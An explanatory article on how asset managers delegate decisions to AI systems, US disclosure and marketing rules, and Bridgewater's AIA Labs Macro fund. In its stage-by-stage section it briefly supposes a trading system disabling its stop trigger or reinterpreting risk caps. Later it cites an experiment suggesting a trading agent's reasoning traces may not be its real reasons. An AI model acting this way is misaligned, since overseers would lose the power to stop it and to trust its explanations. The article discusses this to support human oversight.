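# Delegating investment decisions to AI systems in asset management, and how funds disclose it

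## How a fund reaches a decision and what it must tell investors

Asset management is the business of investing other people's money. A fund pools that money and pays a firm, called an investment adviser in US law, to decide what the fund holds. For most of the industry's history, a person called the portfolio manager made those decisions. Since at least the 1980s, some firms have let computer programs make them, at first using fixed rules and later using statistical methods that find patterns in data. Such a program is an investment model, whether or not it uses machine learning. More recently, firms have begun trying LLM agents, large language models set up to gather information and take actions, such as placing trades, over many steps.

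Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sorts this history into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance) and argues that they differ more in how much of the work the software covers than in how sophisticated it is. This distinction is useful for looking at any fund labelled "AI", because the term can refer to a program that summarises company reports for a human manager or to one that picks every holding. Investors need to know who has decision authority, which is the power to determine which assets a fund holds and in what amounts, as distinct from setting limits or placing the trades. They can rarely watch anyone exercise that authority, so they rely on documents, most of which regulators drew up with human managers in mind.

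### One trade, stage by stage

Suppose a fund with $500 million is considering shares in a retailer. It starts with data such as prices, company filings and perhaps card-spending figures from a vendor. Someone has to choose the sources, pay for them, and make sure each figure is labeled with the date the fund could first have known it. Software can do most of the cleaning, and a language model can read far more filings and news than a team of analysts. But a bad data feed corrupts every later stage, which is a good reason to keep people involved at this stage.

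The model then turns the data into a forecast, for example that the shares will beat the market by 2% over the next month. An AI system can replace a person most completely at this step, because forecasting is what machine learning does. A further calculation uses the forecast, the share's volatility, the cost of trading and what the fund already owns to set the position size, for example 3% of the fund, or $15 million. An AI system can do this too. Two funds with identical forecasts and different sizing rules will hold different portfolios and earn different returns, so a person who controls only the sizing still holds a large part of the decision authority.

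The fund then checks the order against its risk limits, which are caps on position size, borrowing, concentration or loss that bind whoever makes the decisions. If the fund allows no more than 2% in one company, the order shrinks to $10 million. Ordinary software can compare a number with a cap, so an AI system adds little here. A cap would also do little to constrain the system making the decisions if that system could reinterpret it.

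Execution means carrying out a trade after the fund has decided on it, including choosing the timing and the broker. An order for $10 million may be a large share of a day's trading in the stock, so the fund splits it into smaller orders over hours or days. Algorithms took over much of this work from human traders long before language models existed, and a fund can automate all of it while a person still picks every stock.

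Once the fund owns the shares, the firm monitors them by comparing the price it paid with the price at the time of the decision, the returns with the forecast, and the running program with the approved version. Software can flag discrepancies, but it is much harder to tell whether a loss is due to bad luck or a broken model, and a year of returns is seldom enough to show which.

The last power is the power to stop, which means cancelling an order, cutting a position or switching the model off. An automatic trigger can act faster than a person, for example by selling once the fund has lost 10%. If the trading system can disable the trigger, people have lost the power to stop. Switching a model off leaves the fund with whatever the model last bought, and somebody must then decide whether to hold it or sell.

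Gong's scheme has four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. Separating execution from control helps with questions of accountability, because a firm can delegate execution to a program while keeping control.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the most limited form of delegation, the AI reads, forecasts and recommends, and a manager decides what to do. The manager formally keeps the authority to decide, but one who follows 98 of every 100 recommendations has in practice handed most of it to the AI.

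A firm may instead have the AI propose decisions that a person must approve before they take effect, which is known as having a human in the loop. How well this works depends on how much time and information the approver has. Someone who receives 400 proposed trades one hour before the market opens has an average of nine seconds to review each. How often the approver rejects decisions, and why, is better evidence of control than the fact that approval is required.

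Alternatively, the AI system chooses assets and amounts within limits set by people, who can also shut it down. Bridgewater, a large US hedge fund manager, divides the work this way in its AIA Labs Macro fund, where people are also in charge of data and execution. How much the AI decides depends on the limits. If every holding must stay within half a percentage point of its weight in a stock index, the limits determine most of the portfolio and the model makes small adjustments, but if the only limit is a cap on total borrowing, the model determines nearly everything.

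Finally, the AI may do everything, from gathering data to placing trades and monitoring the results. People still choose the system, give it money and can in principle take the money back. Gong thinks "bounded autonomy" is the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents working inside human decision processes as supervised co-pilots, monitoring systems and constrained execution modules. This forecast comes from a conceptual paper, not from data on what funds do.

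A fund can shift between these arrangements without changing its name. In a market crash, people who normally leave the model alone may step in and sell. The fund's track record (its reported past returns) then reflects both the model's decisions and theirs, and an investor cannot credit either without knowing how often people intervened and in which direction.

### The adviser's duty

US law holds the firm responsible whichever arrangement it picks. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interest. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes this duty as a duty of care and a duty of loyalty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, to seek the best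 execution of trades when it selects the brokers, and to monitor throughout the relationship. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interest ahead of the client's and requires it to disclose all material facts about the relationship fully and fairly.

An adviser and its client can shape the adviser's fiduciary duty by agreement. For example, a fund's mandate, the written statement of what a manager may and must do with the money, might limit the adviser to bonds of a certain quality and maturity, and the adviser's obligations then follow those terms. They cannot waive the duty altogether, however sophisticated the client. In a footnote, the SEC says its interpretation also covers automated advisers, or "robo-advisers", which must meet all the requirements of the Act like any other registered adviser. The interpretation predates LLM agents, but its reasoning does not depend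 on which tools an adviser uses. A firm that rents a model from a vendor or lets an agent trade is still the fiduciary, and any AI-specific rules apply in addition to that duty.

The duty of care applies to most stages of a trade. An adviser must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing its advice on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information", which bears on both the data and the forecast. It should evaluate the execution it receives "periodically and systematically". How often it monitors is a material fact that it must disclose. The release leaves open how well an adviser must understand a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. One could argue that testing the outputs is enough, since a firm cannot inspect a human stock-picker's intuition either. The stricter view is that a firm needs to know when its model is operating outside the conditions it learned from,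 which requires some knowledge of how the model works internally. Either view fits the release's standard of reasonableness.

The SEC notes that courts have held that a firm can violate section 206(2) of the Act through simple negligence, while section 206(1) requires scienter, roughly an intent to deceive or recklessness about it. A firm that honestly did not know what its model would do can therefore answer a charge of intent, but perhaps not one of negligence. Telling a client about a practice and obtaining consent also does not by itself satisfy the firm's duty to act in the client's best interest.

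A federal appeals court decided in 2006 that a hedge fund adviser's client is the fund itself, not its investors. The SEC responded the next year with a separate rule, 206(4)-8, that prohibits advisers from misleading investors in a pooled fund. What those investors learn about a model therefore depends heavily on what the adviser tells them in writing.

### What each document reveals, and to whom

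| Document | Who sees it | Main contents | Bearing on who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering memorandum | Prospective investors in a private fund, in confidence | Terms, strategy, fees, risks, conflicts of interest | Often the fullest account, in wording the adviser chooses |
| Prospectus | Anyone; for mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | Objective, main strategies, risks, fees, past returns | Names of the portfolio managers and an outline of the strategy |
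| Form ADV Part 1A | Anyone, online | Data on the firm's ownership, clients, affiliations, disciplinary history and private funds | Very little |
| Form ADV Part 2A | Clients directly; anyone else online | A plain-English brochure with 18 items | Methods of analysis and their material risks |
| Form 13F | Anyone, up to about 45 days after the quarter ends | Long positions in US-listed shares and some related securities | The firm with discretion, but not the person or program behind a holding |
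| Investor letter | Usually existing investors only | Returns and commentary, in no set form | Whatever the adviser volunteers |
| Advertisement | Prospective clients and investors | Claims about services and performance | Claims that the adviser must be able to substantiate |

US investment advisers file Form ADV with the SEC. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2020) describes Part 1 as a check-the-box, fill-in-the-blank form, which regulators use to plan their examinations. Its Schedule D has questions on each private fund, including one about the fund's auditor, as Freshfields' *Form ADV Update Annual Update* (2025) explains. An outsider can learn from Part 1A whether a fund has an independent check on its accounts, but almost nothing about how it chooses investments.

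None of the 18 items in Part 2A of the SEC's *Form ADV*, known as the brochure, deals separately with whether a person or a program makes the final investment choice. Item 4 requires a firm that presents itself as a specialist, for example in quantitative analysis, to explain that service in more detail. Item 8 requires the firm to describe its methods of analysis and strategies, explain the material risks of each significant one, and discuss any unusual risks in detail. A firm could meet the wording of Item 8 with a paragraph about "quantitative models" that would apply equally whether a manager briefly reviews the model's output or has no involvement at all. However, the form's instructions also require the firm to disclose material facts that no item covers, and to correct the brochure promptly if it becomes materially inaccurate. The cover page must carry a notice that the SEC has not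 approved or verified the brochure.

Part 2B of Form ADV shows most clearly that the disclosure rules assume people make the investment decisions. An adviser must give its client a supplement on each supervised individual who makes discretionary decisions about the client's assets, covering that person's education, last five years of work, disciplinary record and supervisor. If the team has more than five people, the adviser need only cover the five with the most responsibility. Advisers do not file these supplements with the SEC. There is no equivalent supplement for an investment model that lists its version, its training data or the person who can switch it off.

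A manager must disclose holdings on Form 13F if it exercised investment discretion over at least $100 million of eligible securities on the last trading day of any month in a year. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) defines investment discretion as the power to determine which securities an account buys or sells, or as making those decisions even when someone else is responsible for them. This is close to decision authority, but the form attaches it to firms and people. A firm with sole discretion adds up its holdings across all its staff, so the filing doesn't show which holdings a model chose.

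The portfolio data is also incomplete. Managers leave out short positions (bets that a price will fall), options they have written, currencies, futures and shares that trade only on foreign exchanges. They may also omit a holding of fewer than 10,000 shares worth less than $200,000. Managers had until 16 November to report their holdings from the end of September 2026, and a stock that a fast-trading model bought and sold between two quarter-ends never appears. Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds report their portfolios in more detail on another form, N-PORT. In February 2026 the SEC proposed to publish that data quarterly again, which would reverse a 2024 move towards more frequent release, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026).

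### The rules on performance claims

A separate rule, the Marketing Rule, governs advertisements by investment advisers. The SEC adopted it in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), which merged older rules on advertising and solicitation. The rule covers an adviser's promotion of its services and its private funds, while advertisements for mutual funds and exchange-traded funds fall mostly under other rules.

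Seven general prohibitions apply to every advertisement. An adviser may not make an untrue statement of a material fact or omit one that the reader needs. It may not state a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate it if the SEC demands. It also may not imply anything misleading, discuss benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks, or select past recommendations or performance periods unfairly. The last prohibition covers anything else that is materially misleading. The duty to substantiate matters most for statements such as "our AI selects every holding", because the firm needs records to back them.

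An adviser that shows gross performance (the return before its fees and expenses) must also show net performance (the return after them) at least as prominently, over the same period and by the same method. Except for private funds, it must also give results for one, five and ten years, or for the life of the portfolio if that is shorter.

An accurate net return can still overstate what a new investor would have kept if fees have since risen. A slide from GIPS Standards (2026), a voluntary code for performance reporting, gives the example of a hypothetical firm marketing its sixth fund with a 2% management fee and a 20% share of profits. The firm's first fund, from 2008, earned 14% before fees and 12% after them, but charged only 1% and 10%. At the sixth fund's rates, an investor would have kept less than 12%. Some advisers had read a footnote in the SEC's adopting release as always requiring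 them to recalculate such figures with the higher fee. In January 2026, SEC staff answered in *Marketing Compliance* (2026) that this depends on the facts of the advertisement and that advisers may show the effect of the fee difference in various ways. Such staff answers have no legal force.

Live returns come from an account that held real money and paid real trading costs. A backtest simulates what a strategy would have earned on past data. It is open to errors that a live record is not, above all look-ahead leakage, where the simulated system uses information that was not available on the simulated date. Language models are especially prone to this because their training text can cover events after that date. For example, a model trained on text up to 2025 may be tested on 2022 even though its training text describes what happened that year.

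The Marketing Rule treats backtests as hypothetical performance, along with model portfolios and targeted or projected returns, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Marketing Rule Outline* (2023). An adviser may advertise such figures only if it has policies designed to ensure that they are relevant to the likely financial situation and goals of the intended audience. It must also give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figures, and their risks and limitations. In practice, this keeps most backtests out of mass advertising.

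The SEC's marketing rule protects hedge fund investors less than an adviser's other clients in one-on-one communications. A message to a single person normally falls outside the rule, but it counts as an advertisement if it includes hypothetical performance, according to K&L Gates' *Marketing & Advertising Checklist* (2023). Pickard Djinis and Pisarri's *Adviser Marketing* (2021) describes an exception for advisers who show hypothetical performance one-on-one to a current or prospective investor in a private fund. A fund can therefore present an AI model's backtest to an investor in a private meeting, subject only to the general law against fraud. The firm warns that the same pages count as an advertisement if the fund includes them in the materials for every meeting.

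### The Sharpe ratio, the length of a record and luck

Funds often condense a record into the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the cash rate divided by the volatility of returns, normally per year:

S = (average return − cash rate) / volatility

A fund that earns 12% a year before fees and expenses while cash pays 4%, with volatility of 8%, has a gross Sharpe ratio of 1.0. If fees and expenses take four percentage points and leave volatility unchanged, the net ratio is 0.5. In March 2025 the SEC's staff accepted that an adviser may advertise the gross ratio without the net ratio if it labels the ratio as gross and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently, over a period that includes the one used to calculate the ratio. The staff declined to decide whether a Sharpe ratio is "performance". If it is not, it cannot be hypothetical performance either, as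 GIPS Standards points out. A ratio from a backtest might then escape the special conditions for hypothetical performance, but the general prohibitions would still apply.

To judge whether a ratio reflects skill, one compares the average return with the uncertainty around it. Over T years the standard error of the yearly average is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average excess return by that error gives the t-statistic, which comes to

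t = S × √T

Statisticians often take a t of about 2 as the threshold, since a strategy with no skill would reach it by chance only about once in 44 tries. The expected t is the yearly ratio times √T, where T is the length of the record in years. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5, which is respectable, therefore needs 16 years to reach an expected t of 2. At a ratio of 1.0 it needs four years, and at 2.0 one year. After 16 years, about half of all managers with a true ratio of 0.5 would still have a t below 2, and a four-in-five chance of reaching 2 would take about 32 years. Using daily returns instead of yearly ones does not shorten this. With n trading days in a year, the daily ratio is the yearly one divided by √n, but the record holds n times as many returns, which multiplies t by √n, so t stays the same.

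The formula assumes that volatility is steady and that returns do not depend on one another. A strategy that makes small gains but occasionally suffers a huge loss violates this assumption, and its results look excellent until the loss occurs. Also, a firm that rebuilds its investment model every year will, even after 16 years of returns, have only a one-year record for its current model.

Choosing the best of many strategies makes the problem worse. If 100 independent strategies with no skill each run for one year (T = 1), their measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, and there is a 90% chance that at least one exceeds 2. A ratio of 2.5 would be about a 1-in-160 result for a single unskilled strategy, but the winner's expected ratio for the following year is still zero. Longer records reduce this effect without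 removing it. Over five years, the best of the 100 would still average about 1.1.

A fund can backtest 100 strategies in an afternoon instead of trying them for a year, but the best of them may look good only by luck. An analyst who knows how many were tried can correct for this. With 100 independent tries, the best strategy needs a t-statistic of about 3.3 before the chance of a lucky pass falls to 5%. Variants of one idea tend to resemble each other, so 100 of them amount to fewer independent tries, and the best result is somewhat less extreme. The Marketing Rule's conditions on hypothetical performance do not expressly include the number of discarded attempts among the criteria and assumptions that an adviser must explain, and a reader cannot make the correction without that number.

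## Bridgewater's AIA Labs Macro fund

On 1 July 2024 Bridgewater Associates, the Connecticut hedge fund manager that Ray Dalio founded in 1975, began trading a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that more than half a dozen clients had put in almost $2 billion. It is a macro fund, meaning it bets on whole economies through stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. Bridgewater set up its AIA Labs division in early 2023 to build an "artificial investment associate", or AIA. From late 2023 until the launch, the firm tested the strategy with about $100 million inside Pure Alpha, its flagship macro fund.

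Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's three co-chief investment officers, runs the fund. He told Basak that people would help with functions including risk management, data acquisition and trade execution, and that investors often asked him how he would keep the machine from getting out of control. The system therefore has most of the decision authority, within limits that people set. Jensen's list does not show how tight those limits are or whether the risk managers can reduce a position they dislike.

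### How Bridgewater says the system works

For decades Bridgewater has run what it calls an expert system. Its staff write down how they think markets work, for example that unexpectedly high inflation tends to push bond prices down, and computers apply those rules. In the AIA fund, the system is supposed to come up with the rules itself. According to Institutional Investor (2026), people at AIA train the machine that does this, while in Bridgewater's other strategies AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules.

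Bridgewater calls the core of the system a Reasoning Engine. In a note on Bloomberg's coverage, Bridgewater said the engine combines models for tabular data (such as prices and wages), reasoning tools and large language models. Jensen did not think language models could do the job alone. He told Basak in 2024 that they hallucinate and do not know what greed or fear is, or which causes are likely to have which effects. In one early trial, the system was asked how asset prices would move if Donald Trump won the election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

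Bridgewater's web page *AIA Labs* explains why the firm wants a system that represents the causes of price movements. A statistical model learns patterns from the past, and a pattern can vanish when its cause does. For instance, stocks and bonds often moved in opposite directions in the two decades before 2022, then fell together that year as inflation rose. A model based only on the earlier pattern would have predicted that bonds would cushion the fall in stocks. This is a good reason to want a causal model, but the page describes no test that would show Bridgewater has one.

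The page gives more detail about data. Bridgewater has a "bitemporal" database, which records both the date a figure refers to and the date it became known. Statistical agencies often revise growth figures months later, and such a database can supply the figure investors had on a given day. This prevents look-ahead leakage from later revisions, but not from a language model's training text.

Bridgewater also relies on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before answering. The firm argues that traces let its staff find errors and help the systems learn. This assumes that the written steps are the model's real reasons. An experiment with a simulated trading agent, described later, casts doubt on that assumption.

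The firm also says it is building systems that learn continuously from their own live performance, so the program trading now may differ a good deal from the one that earned the fund's returns in 2025. Some of the changes are visible in AIA Labs' research. In June 2026 its researchers wrote on the same page that even the simplest tasks in an investor's job are surprisingly hard for language models. They reported that a model they had trained to filter information beat the leading general models at a fraction of the cost.

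### The AIA Forecaster study

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) is the published work that comes closest to an investment decision. It describes a system that estimates the probability of yes-or-no events, such as whether a company will release a product by a given date. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each decides what to search for in the news, reads the results, searches again and gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for points where the ten disagree and runs its own searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten.

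The last step is a statistical correction. Language models hedge, giving 60% where 85% would be right, so the system pushes every forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by √3:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

The correction raises a forecast of 70% to 81%. It improves a forecast only if the original was on the right side of 50%, and otherwise makes the forecast worse.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They compared the system with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and with the odds implied by prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs.

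| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, updated | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| ForecastBench, prediction-market questions only | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| MarketLiquid | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | – | 0.1111 |

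On ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the system did about as well as the superforecasters. Its lead on the two larger sets was small enough to be due to chance (p-values of 0.15 and 0.09). It also beat the market on the 76 prediction-market questions, but it had seen the market price for those. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

MarketLiquid, which the researchers built from questions on politics, economics and technology, was harder, and the market's forecasts were more accurate than the system's. Combining the two, with two-thirds of the weight on the market, lowered the score to 0.106, so the system's forecasts seem to contain information that the price does not reflect. However, the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, and all five questions from a market share one outcome. Alur and colleagues' test treats the questions as independent, so it probably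 understates the uncertainty.

The researchers worried most about leakage because nearly all the questions concerned events that had already happened. A search for news from before July 2024 could return a page with a live price from 2025. They had another model flag such leaks and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained one. Dropping everything flagged moved the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, but the flagging missed nine of the 25 real leaks in a sample of 502 results that they checked by hand. When they swapped in an open model from OpenAI, it appeared to beat the market on MarketLiquid. They called this result a mirage after finding that 17% of its searches had leaked and that the leaks affected 57% of the questions.

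The 64 live markets avoid this problem because nobody yet knew the answers. The system scored slightly better than the market on these questions, but the sample is too small to show whether it is the better forecaster. All these scores come from a system built on o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

Even a perfect version of this study would not show that a fund can make money, because an investor profits only when the price is wrong. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents and the true chance is 65%. Buying it earns five cents on average, or one cent if the gap between buying and selling prices takes four. If the price is already 65 cents, a flawless forecast earns nothing. Alur and colleagues set aside transaction costs and margin requirements, and they note that a trader could not. The markets were also small. A market could qualify as liquid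 with 5,000 contracts traded, worth a few thousand dollars at $1 each, while the fund manages several billion. A yes-or-no forecast also does not determine how large a position should be or when to close it. The researchers caution that their work does not remove the need for human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

### What the documents say about who decides

Investors in the fund receive a confidential offering memorandum. Everyone else has to rely on Bridgewater's website and its Form ADV, which use different wording to describe the AI's role in investment decisions.

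Bridgewater describes this delegation most plainly on the strategy's risk page, *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*. The firm writes that AIA uses AI tools to "generate the investment logic" that the strategy then implements. It adds that it "will utilize" AI tools directly for investment and asset allocation decisions once it has determined that such use, and the oversight of it, is consistent with its obligations to the strategy. When AI writes rules for ordinary software to apply, a person can read a new rule before it moves any money, but when AI chooses the positions directly, a person can check only the positions and any reasoning the system writes down. Bridgewater does not say on the page whether anyone must approve a new rule before the strategy trades on it.

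At the bottom of the AIA Labs page, Bridgewater uses nearly the same paragraph with one word changed, so that the firm "may utilize" AI tools directly for decisions. Higher up on the same page, it writes that its systems "now manage billions of dollars". The difference has an innocent explanation, since the notice covers the whole firm and most of its strategies may never delegate a decision to an AI. In its 2019 interpretation of the adviser's duty, the SEC said that telling clients an adviser "may" have a conflict of interest is not adequate when the conflict already exists. This does not apply directly to a method of investing, which is not a conflict, but a reader of "may" could reasonably think that the practice has not begun.

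In its March 2026 brochure (Part 2A of its Form ADV), Bridgewater states in the present tense that it uses AI tools directly for investment and asset allocation decisions in specific strategies, according to *Bridgewater Associates, LP* (2026), a summary by the data vendor sec-api.io. The summary also quotes Bridgewater as listing "using artificial intelligence and machine learning to generate returns in markets" among its new sources of alpha (returns that come from skill). Sec-api.io reports checking every quotation character by character against the 51-page original. Bridgewater named no AI strategy in the equivalent passage of an earlier brochure, which has figures for the end of 2023.

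The description of the Investment Committee also changed, from overseeing the investment process in the earlier brochure to being responsible for all aspects of it in 2026, including "the governance and delegation of investment decision-making authority", in the vendor's summary. Jensen leads the committee with Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour. The new wording suits a firm that has begun to delegate to a machine, though it would also cover delegation to a junior manager. The committee can presumably take back authority it grants, so these three people are the most likely to have the power to stop the system. The summary does not describe what would lead them to do so.

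The day-to-day limits are clearer. According to *Bridgewater Associates, LP*, a group called Portfolio Implementation checks positions daily against guidelines coded into the portfolio construction system, and a separate process checks compliance again. The guidelines can include volatility targets, caps on positions and exposure, and prohibited investments. The second check is useful because a faulty investment model could not easily corrupt it. KPMG audits the fund's vehicles, but an auditor verifies that the positions exist and have the stated value, not whether the system had a good reason to hold them.

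Bridgewater's risk warnings are in tension with its promotional text. On the AIA Labs page, it describes systems that "articulate their logic in ways that enable interrogation". In the brochure, it warns of hallucinations, which it describes as fabricated data that looks authentic, and says opacity can make review and oversight harder as tasks grow more complex. Both could be accurate, because a system can explain simple conclusions well and complicated ones badly. But lawyers write risk warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, and firms write web pages to attract clients and recruits, so neither is good evidence of how well Bridgewater's staff can follow the systems' reasoning.

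### Errors that clients do not hear about

*Bridgewater Associates, LP* quotes the brochure in which the firm tells clients that hardware and software errors are an inherent risk of investing with a systematic manager. The firm also says there that it "generally does not expect to disclose to Clients hardware or software errors" that it detects. Under its policy, only breaches of a client's guidelines and execution mistakes that someone has to reverse count as trade errors.

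Suppose a language model outputs a made-up inflation figure and the system sells $50 million of bonds because of it. The sale is within the fund's limits and the traders carry it out correctly, so under the policy there has been no trade error. It might count as a software error, which Bridgewater would not normally report, or as no error at all, since the firm warns elsewhere that AI outputs will inevitably contain some inaccuracy. Either way, the client sees only a slightly better or worse return that month.

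The policy covers the whole firm and makes some sense for a manager whose computers apply thousands of rules. Its programmers must often find small bugs, most of them harmless, and clients notified of every one would soon stop reading the notices. Disclosure could also reveal how the models work. But the policy also covers a bug that loses 3% of the fund. The word "generally" lets Bridgewater report serious errors, and its fiduciary duty to disclose material facts may require it to, but Bridgewater decides which errors are serious. Clients who want more certainty would have to negotiate for it, for instance by asking for a duty to report any error above a set size. A similar problem, unreported changes to a model, came to light at Two Sigma, another quantitative manager.

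### Returns

Bridgewater does not publish the fund's returns, so reporters rely on unnamed sources. Sen (2025), writing for Reuters on 31 December, reported a return of 11.9% for the year to 29 December 2025, against 33% for Pure Alpha. Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, and Institutional Investor both reported 11% for the fund and 34% for Pure Alpha over the full year. The differences could come from the two extra days of trading, rounding, or a different class of the fund. The outlets may all have spoken to the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

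*Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026) reported a return of 8.1% for both funds in the first half of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), again citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, gives the latest figures: 16.4% for AIA up to 29 September and 18.4% for Pure Alpha over nine months. The annualised return since late 2023 rose from 11.3% in the July report to 13.2%, which is consistent with a gain of nearly 8% in the third quarter.

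Bridgewater could advertise these numbers. In notices to the SEC about two of the fund's legal entities, it claimed Rule 506(c), an exemption that permits public advertising as long as every buyer is an accredited investor (Bridgewater, 2025; Bridgewater, 2026). An advertisement would have to satisfy the Marketing Rule, including the requirement to show returns after fees. A leak doesn't have to meet these conditions, and neither Sen nor Kumar states whether the AIA figures are before or after fees. Bridgewater declined to comment to Kumar, but its website promotes the Institutional Investor article, which cites "someone who has seen the results" for the returns.

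Institutional Investor calls the two products "AIA Labs 15" and "Pure Alpha 18 Percent". The 18 is a volatility target. Bridgewater calls the product the "Pure Alpha 18% Volatility Strategy" in its note on the 2024 coverage, and an older performance disclosure gives a target tracking error of 18% against cash, which is equivalent. The 15 is very probably a volatility target too, judging by the names of other Bridgewater strategies (All Weather 10, Asia Total Return 15). If so, Pure Alpha targets a fifth more risk, and dividing each product's return by its target gives a fairer comparison.

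| Period | AIA | Pure Alpha | AIA ÷ 15 | Pure Alpha ÷ 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% | 0.73 | 1.89 |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| January to September 2026 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The adjustment explains little of the gap in 2025. In 2026 it puts AIA slightly ahead, although Pure Alpha earned more. Subtracting the return on cash, about 4% a year, does not change the order in either period.

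Pure Alpha has performed much better than the AIA strategy since AIA started. Institutional Investor gives Pure Alpha's return as 11% a year for 2023 to 2025. Basak reported a 7.6% loss for 2023, and the fund gained 34% in 2025, which implies a return of roughly 10% for 2024. Including the first nine months of 2026, Pure Alpha has returned about 22% a year since the start of 2024, compared with AIA's 13.2% since late 2023. But Pure Alpha returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, by Kumar's account, so AIA happened to start just before Pure Alpha's best run in years.

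Luck could easily explain all of this. If both funds hit their volatility targets, chance alone moves each one-year ratio by about 1 in a typical year, and the difference between two unrelated funds by about 1.4. The gap in 2025 was about 1.2. AIA's own record is also short. Assuming cash paid 4.5% a year, a 13.2% return with 15% volatility gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6 and, over less than three years, a t-statistic of about 1. At that ratio, the expected t-statistic would take about 12 years to reach 2. Actual volatility can differ substantially from the target, and if it was only 8%, the t-statistic is about 1.8. Sen, Kumar and Hedgeweek do not report the actual volatility or the correlation between the two funds. The correlation matters to a client who holds both, because a fund with lower returns can still improve a portfolio if it makes its money at different times.

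Another weakness of the since-launch figure is that it starts in late 2023, so it appears to include the months when Bridgewater was testing the strategy inside Pure Alpha. The test used real money, which makes it better evidence than a backtest, but Bridgewater would probably not have opened the fund if the test had gone badly.

In the headline of *Bridgewater* (2026), published in November, the German site finanzen.net claimed in effect that the AI beats the market but not the humans. Neither claim is well supported. By Sen's figures, the S&P 500 rose about 17% in 2025 up to 29 December and 9.7% in the first half of 2026, more than AIA in both periods. AIA did beat cash, which is a more natural benchmark for a macro fund. Other macro funds did better than AIA in 2025, with an average gain of 15% by the end of November, according to a Goldman Sachs report that Sen cites.

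Pure Alpha's human investors also work with machines, since the fund runs on the expert system. Jensen oversees both Pure Alpha and AIA, and Bridgewater writes that AIA's tools go into Pure Alpha while feedback from Pure Alpha's investors improves AIA. According to Bridgewater's staff profiles, Aaron Linsky, the founding technology chief of AIA Labs, now has the job of extending its methods across the group that runs Pure Alpha. Comparing the two funds' returns reveals less about AI as the firm shares more of its research between them.

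### How much money the system manages

At the turn of the year Sen called AIA a $5-billion fund, and Kumar wrote that it had raised more than $5 billion. By July 2026 Sen reported that it managed about $4.5 billion. Hedgeweek reported more than $4.5 billion in October, and finanzen.net repeated the $4.5 billion figure in November. A fund that held $5 billion and gained 8.1% would have grown to $5.4 billion by the end of June. If both of Sen's figures correctly measure the fund's assets, clients withdrew about $900 million more than they put in during that half-year. Alternatively, the $5 billion may count all the money clients had ever committed, and the $4.5 billion what the fund held.

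Form ADV gives a higher number. *Bridgewater Associates, LP* lists two vehicles, Bridgewater AIA Labs Macro Trading Company II with $3.68 billion and Bridgewater AIA Labs Macro Trading Company with $3.28 billion, for a total of $6.96 billion. These are gross assets, before subtracting borrowing and other debts, which are usually large in a macro fund. For the whole firm, Bridgewater reports $150.2 billion on the form's gross measure but $102.4 billion of client assets in its brochure, a ratio of 1.47. Dividing $6.96 billion by that ratio gives about $4.7 billion, which is between the two press figures. This is only a rough check, because the ratio surely differs from fund to fund.

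Clients seem to invest through separate entities with similar names, such as the Delaware and Cayman funds in the SEC notices. Bridgewater's *Form 5500* (2025), a filing for entities that pool US pension money, covers another of these entities and begins on 28 June 2024, the last working day before the launch. Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP* (2026) marks the smaller trading company as a master fund, which pools money from other funds. Adding the client-facing funds to the trading companies could therefore count some of the same dollars twice, so the $6.96 billion figure excludes the client-facing funds.

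The two trading companies' assets would overlap only if one had invested in the other. This is possible because Hedge Funds List also marks the smaller one as a fund of funds, which holds stakes in other funds. But if all of the smaller company's money were invested in the larger one, together they would have only $3.68 billion of gross assets, less than the $4.5 billion that reporters give for the strategy. The smaller company more likely invests in Bridgewater's short-term investment fund, which has $21.7 billion, belongs mostly to the firm and its related persons, and probably holds spare cash for the other funds.

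## Exchange-traded funds that follow an AI model's picks

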